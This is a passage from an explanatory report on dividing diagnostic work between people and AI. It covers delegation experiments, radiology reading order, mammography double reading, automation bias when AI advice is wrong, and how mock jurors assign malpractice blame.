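Weighted by their shares, the three changes cancel almost exactly, which accounts for the average effect of nearly zero.

#### One or the other, but rarely both

The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray. For every level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the prediction. They weighed the cost of mistakes against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, an abnormally white area of the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. As the assumed cost rises, radiologists should take part in up to half of the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. The assignment with the fewest harmful errors was better than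 using radiologists for every case and saved about $5 per patient.

This is because the AI's help was most valuable when it was confident that nothing was wrong, and in those cases the AI was more accurate alone. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologist was more accurate without its prediction. For a radiologist who combined the prediction perfectly with their own judgement, the best policy would be to show it in nearly all the cases they read, so training might change the conclusion. The calculation also considers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. A radiologist who receives an X-ray because the AI was unsure may guess the reason and behave differently.

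Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar result with people checking facts online. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, this time with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction had negligible benefit once the AI was deciding the confident cases. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than underestimating the AI's. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

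### Who should hand over the case?

In the policies above, software assigns the cases, but people can also choose which cases to hand to the AI. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared delegation by people with delegation by the AI. Its 449 online participants each chose one of ten categories for each of 100 photographs. The AI, an image classifier from Google, classified 77 of them correctly. Some participants could hand any photograph to the AI. They knew its overall accuracy but did not see its answers. In the reverse arrangement, the AI handed participants every photograph on which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

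| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who may hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which hands uncertain photographs to people | 87.0% |
| The right answer whenever either has it | 89.9% |

The gain for people who could delegate may be due to chance (p = 0.12). They delegated fewer than one in five of the hard photographs, and no more of the very hard ones than of the moderately hard ones. A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether people lacked a good strategy for delegating. Explaining to participants that they should delegate every photograph they were not certain about raised accuracy by 1.9 points, but this could be due to chance. Applying the same strategy automatically, based on the certainty participants reported, raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither group was significantly more accurate than the AI alone.

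The journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), attributes this to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people could not accurately judge what they knew. Their certainty did partly track their accuracy. On photographs they kept, they were right 43% of the time when least certain and 87% when most certain. But their sense of certainty was apparently too imprecise for them to delegate well. A doctor who misjudges which X-rays are hard would have the same problem with a delegate button as with a request button.

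Good self-knowledge isn't quite enough either, because people also need to know where the AI is strong. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a person who groups cases that look alike and delegates a group if the AI does better on it on average. In this model, the AI that is most accurate on its own doesn't always produce the best joint results. Suppose that half of the X-rays show adults and half show children, and that a doctor is right on 90% of the adults and 60% of the children. The doctor would delegate only the children to either of two programs. The first is right on 85% of the adults and 75% of the children, so it averages 80% alone and 82.5% with the doctor. The second is right on 60% of the adults and 95% of the children, so it averages only 77.5% alone but 92.5% with the doctor.

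#### An AI that doesn't know when it is wrong

The 87% for delegation by the AI needs some caution. The researchers calculated it after the experiment from people's answers to all 100 photographs, so nobody worked through only the photographs the AI would have delegated. The AI's confidence was also unusually reliable, averaging 76.9%, almost exactly its accuracy.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much smaller gains from delegation on harder material. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions on specialist knowledge, long documents, factual claims and the detection of deception. When each question went to whichever side seemed more reliable, judging by confidence, 69.3% of answers were right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so no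 such method could add more than 8.9 points. This one added only 0.4 because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In the photograph experiment, the equivalent limit was 12.9 points, and delegation by the AI gained 10.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also tried showing people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting right answers, and their accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong. Advice can therefore still help when delegation offers little benefit.

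### What separation gives up

A vote ignores how confident each doctor is, so a hunch counts as much as a certainty. The radiology experiment gives an idea of how much accuracy this loses. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a patient with a condition received a higher probability than a patient without it. This happened 85% of the time with the AI's predictions alone, and 88% of the time when a statistical formula combined them with the radiologist's own probabilities. The radiologist had not seen the AI's prediction, so this gain requires no exchange between them, only software that collects two probabilities instead of two yes-or-no answers. The software needs past cases to learn how to weight the probabilities, whereas the tree needs none. Radiologists might also start to exaggerate their probabilities if they knew that a formula would give them only partial weight.

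The reasons behind a judgement are harder to replace. Suppose the first doctor pressed on the wrist, found no pain and answered "no fracture", while the program mistook an old, healed break for a new one. A second doctor who sees only the image may agree with the program, unaware that the wrist was painless, which is the most useful fact about the patient. The hospital could pass on the examination notes but withhold both answers, which would keep the second judgement fairly independent. The ten datasets provide little evidence about this kind of loss, because in most of the tasks everyone judged the same image, video or short text.

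People who never see the AI's answers can't learn from them. The physicians in the experiment by Yin and colleagues gained from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. But not showing people the AI's answers keeps their views varied. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), other work by Fügener and colleagues found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike, so that groups working with AI were far less effective than groups without it. Berger and colleagues hope that independent judgement will also protect people's skills, but they can't test this with their data because nobody in the data used the tree for months or years.

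## Reading order in medical imaging practice

In a radiology department, reading order is a working rule. It affects how many scans a radiologist can report in a day and how a court may view a missed cancer. Short experiments usually measure neither effect. Regulators also restrict the choice of order.

### Which uses regulators allow

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that in early 2023, most commercial programs were validated as concurrent readers (AI-first) or second readers (AI-follow). None was licensed as a first reader, where the radiologist checks only the AI's results. The guide says junior radiologists on call might work this way anyway.

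In 2022 a program called ChestLink received clearance in Europe to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained a certificate for software that reports normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026). Both uses are delegation, since nobody reads the images that the software reports as normal.

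American examples from 2026 keep the radiologist involved. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a newly cleared program that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Software that drafts whole reports is at an earlier stage. Aidoc's First Read (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026) and a similar product from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, company release, 2026) have breakthrough device designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale. A radiologist using such software would start from a finished answer and edit it.

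Triage software creates another reading order by moving urgent scans to the top of the worklist. In one hospital deployment described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), this cut the average wait for a report on scans showing a clot in the lung from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. However, the radiologist learns what the software suspects before opening the scan. The review points out that trainees then lose the chance to assess the scan without a hint.

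### Reading time and detection

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Reading took 11% to 30% less time when radiologists saw the AI's output as they read (concurrent use), and 11% to 26% more time when they saw it only after their own reading (second-reader use). In the two studies that compared the orders directly, radiologists found about two percentage points more of the nodules with the AI as second reader.

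If reading a scan takes ten minutes without AI and each patient has one nodule, second-reader use would take about 220 to 560 minutes longer than concurrent use over 100 scans and find two more nodules. That is roughly two to five hours of a radiologist's time per extra nodule, and most nodules are harmless. In the American screening trial that Ewals and colleagues cite, 96.4% of positive findings were benign. Ewals and colleagues consider concurrent reading much more feasible because it saves time and radiologists have full schedules.

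The estimate is rough because the time ranges come from different studies, all of which had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. It is also unclear whether radiologists save time because the AI takes them straight to the nodules or because they search the rest of the lung less carefully, as they would with automation bias. Only eight of the 17 papers described what radiologists could do with the AI's results.

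In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that AI detection and triage programs can slow radiologists down, because radiologists have to check every mark and decide which ones are false.

### When an AI replaces the first of two readers

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, with further discussion if they disagree. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested an arrangement in which the second reader saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI. Four other radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer.

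Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Yet second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than from a radiologist. When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first.

Both results can hold because the AI made many more errors to begin with. Working alone, it was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. Combining these figures with the final accuracy and the rate of agreement between readers gives a rough picture of every 1,000 readings:

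| | Radiologist first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader wrong | 155 | 260 |
| Wrong opinions that the second reader corrected | 39 | 133 |
| Right opinions that the second reader overturned | 34 | 65 |
| Wrong at the end | 150 | 192 |

Second readers corrected about half of the AI's 260 errors and a quarter of the radiologists' 155, which left about 130 AI errors and 115 radiologist errors. They also overturned the AI's correct opinions about twice as often as the radiologists' (9% compared with 4%), so part of the difference in correction rates is that they disagreed with the AI more often. The counts are approximate because the paper's table of first and second readings implies a lower accuracy for first readers than its other figures do.

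The AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. The statistical model accounted for whether the first opinion was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was. However, second readers did correct a first reader's error more often when the researchers told them who had read first (19.1% of cases) than when they did not (13.6%). Both figures include human and AI first readers.

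Scepticism also had a downside. As first readers, the AI and the radiologists found almost the same share of cancers (83.6% and 84.3%), but after the second reading the shares were 85.2% with the AI first and 90.7% with a radiologist first. On 13 occasions a second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but none dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked. The AI's false alarms therefore don't fully explain the lower final accuracy.

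The readers also behaved differently from radiologists in a real programme. Adjusted to the normal frequency of cancer, their recall rate was 168 women per 1,000 with a radiologist first and 208 with the AI first, compared with about 42 in the German programme described below. They had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the set contained far more cancers than usual. The researchers had also chosen the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' detection of cancer, and a stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms.

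#### Keeping the two readings apart

An AI can replace one of two readers without showing its answer to the other. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. However, 38% more cases needed further discussion. Later evidence from the trial suggests that radiologists in these discussions gave the AI's flags less weight than their colleagues' flags. Separate readings therefore protect the initial judgement, but radiologists can still discount the AI when they settle disagreements.

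*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes an even closer match to the hybrid confirmation tree. In a simulation by Ng and colleagues with more than 280,000 mammography examinations, the AI counted as the second reader only if it agreed with the first radiologist. Otherwise, a second radiologist read the case. This maintained screening performance while reducing human second readings by up to 87%.

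### Following wrong advice on mammograms

In a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues compared the two orders when the AI was wrong. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, first without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and heat maps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers did not tell the radiologists that they had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

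AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the results for the shifted cases:

| | AI-first: followed the wrong advice | AI-follow: changed a right answer to match it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation only | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| Recommendation and heat map | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Answering first gave no clear protection. The AI-follow figure may understate how often radiologists abandoned a right answer, because it includes cases where their first answer was wrong and they had no right one to abandon. If their first answers were right 86% of the time, as their unaided answers were on the other mammograms, they abandoned about 39% of the right ones. The AI-first figure, however, may include mistakes that they would have made without advice.

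Pesapane and colleagues call the AI-follow result "anchoring-related", although the common argument about timing links anchoring to AI-first. Their radiologists did not keep to their first answers, unlike the veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. A shift of one category is small, and it may be sensible for a radiologist who believes the AI is usually right. The study therefore measures overreliance in both orders, and whether it amounts to bias depends on how accurate the radiologists had reason to think the AI was.

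The benefit of heat maps is also uncertain, because all participants used them in the last session, after reading the same mammograms twice. If the maps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they could also have revealed which recommendations had been altered, which wouldn't happen with a genuine error. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised experiment in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent this.

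The study had only two radiologists at each level of experience, so it provides little evidence about who is most vulnerable. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% when the supposed AI was right to 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, so some of the readers' deference was reasonable.

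Radiologists may also change an answer because the AI made them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. Those who changed a rating were about as likely to say the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

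### Radiologists who choose their own order

A hospital can prescribe a reading order, but radiologists may not follow it. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, and each could use either their usual software or a viewer from Vara with two AI features.

The AI tagged examinations as "normal" in the worklist if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. It also gave a form of conditional advice, called the safety net. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer displayed an alert, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of the accepted cases. It will take two to three years of follow-up to establish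 how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

Radiologists could see the tag before they opened the images, and some used it to choose their software. They read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images together for much of the study, and because suspicious cases were easier to discuss when colleagues had marked them in the same software. But radiologists who switched for the suspicious cases lost the AI viewer's safety net on the examinations where it might have helped.

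This habit also made the two groups hard to compare, because more of the suspicious examinations were in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical method that accounts for which radiologists read each case and whether the AI had tagged it "normal". The method gives most weight to cases that could easily have ended up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI viewer | Without AI viewer |
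|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the difference in cancers found and reversed the difference in recalls. Several checks supported it, including a test for an effect where none should exist, which found almost none. But the favourable result on recalls depends on this correction, which the researchers had not originally planned. A trial that assigned the viewer at random would not need it.

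Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no AI prediction. Some of this difference must come from the images, since clearly normal examinations are quicker to read. The study has no reading times without AI, so it can't show how much the tag itself sped up reading. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may work partly through automation bias, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The radiologists did not always accept the tag, and found 20 cancers in examinations tagged "normal".

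The researchers also calculated the results if nobody had read those examinations. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the group without AI, with 57% fewer readings. The 20 cancers, about 1.2% of all those found in the AI group, would have gone unnoticed. Vara's new certificate allows something similar to leaving these examinations unread.

### How jurors view one reading or two

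AI-first reading saves time, but AI-follow reading may carry less legal risk. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the legal risk with 282 mock jurors in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). In the invented case, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

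Half of the jurors read that a radiologist had looked at a scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and missed the bleeding. The others read that the same radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it, and missed the bleeding both times. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had looked twice (52.9%) than when the radiologist had looked once (74.7%, p = 0.0002).

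Bernstein and colleagues suggest that two readings should in theory also prevent anchoring and reduce automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* The experiment didn't test this because it measured opinions about blame, and the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the lower legal risk.

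Information about the AI's accuracy also changes how jurors assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which half of the jurors sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed. The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Jurors were harsher when the AI had found a problem that the radiologist had missed.

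Radiologists who expect this may accept an AI's positive finding partly to protect themselves. Their switch rate would then rise for legal reasons, even if they read the image and weighed the advice without bias. A recorded first reading could also count against them. If a radiologist first reports a bleed and then drops it because the AI wrongly labels the scan normal, the record will show that they abandoned a correct answer. Bernstein and colleagues' jurors did not judge such a case.
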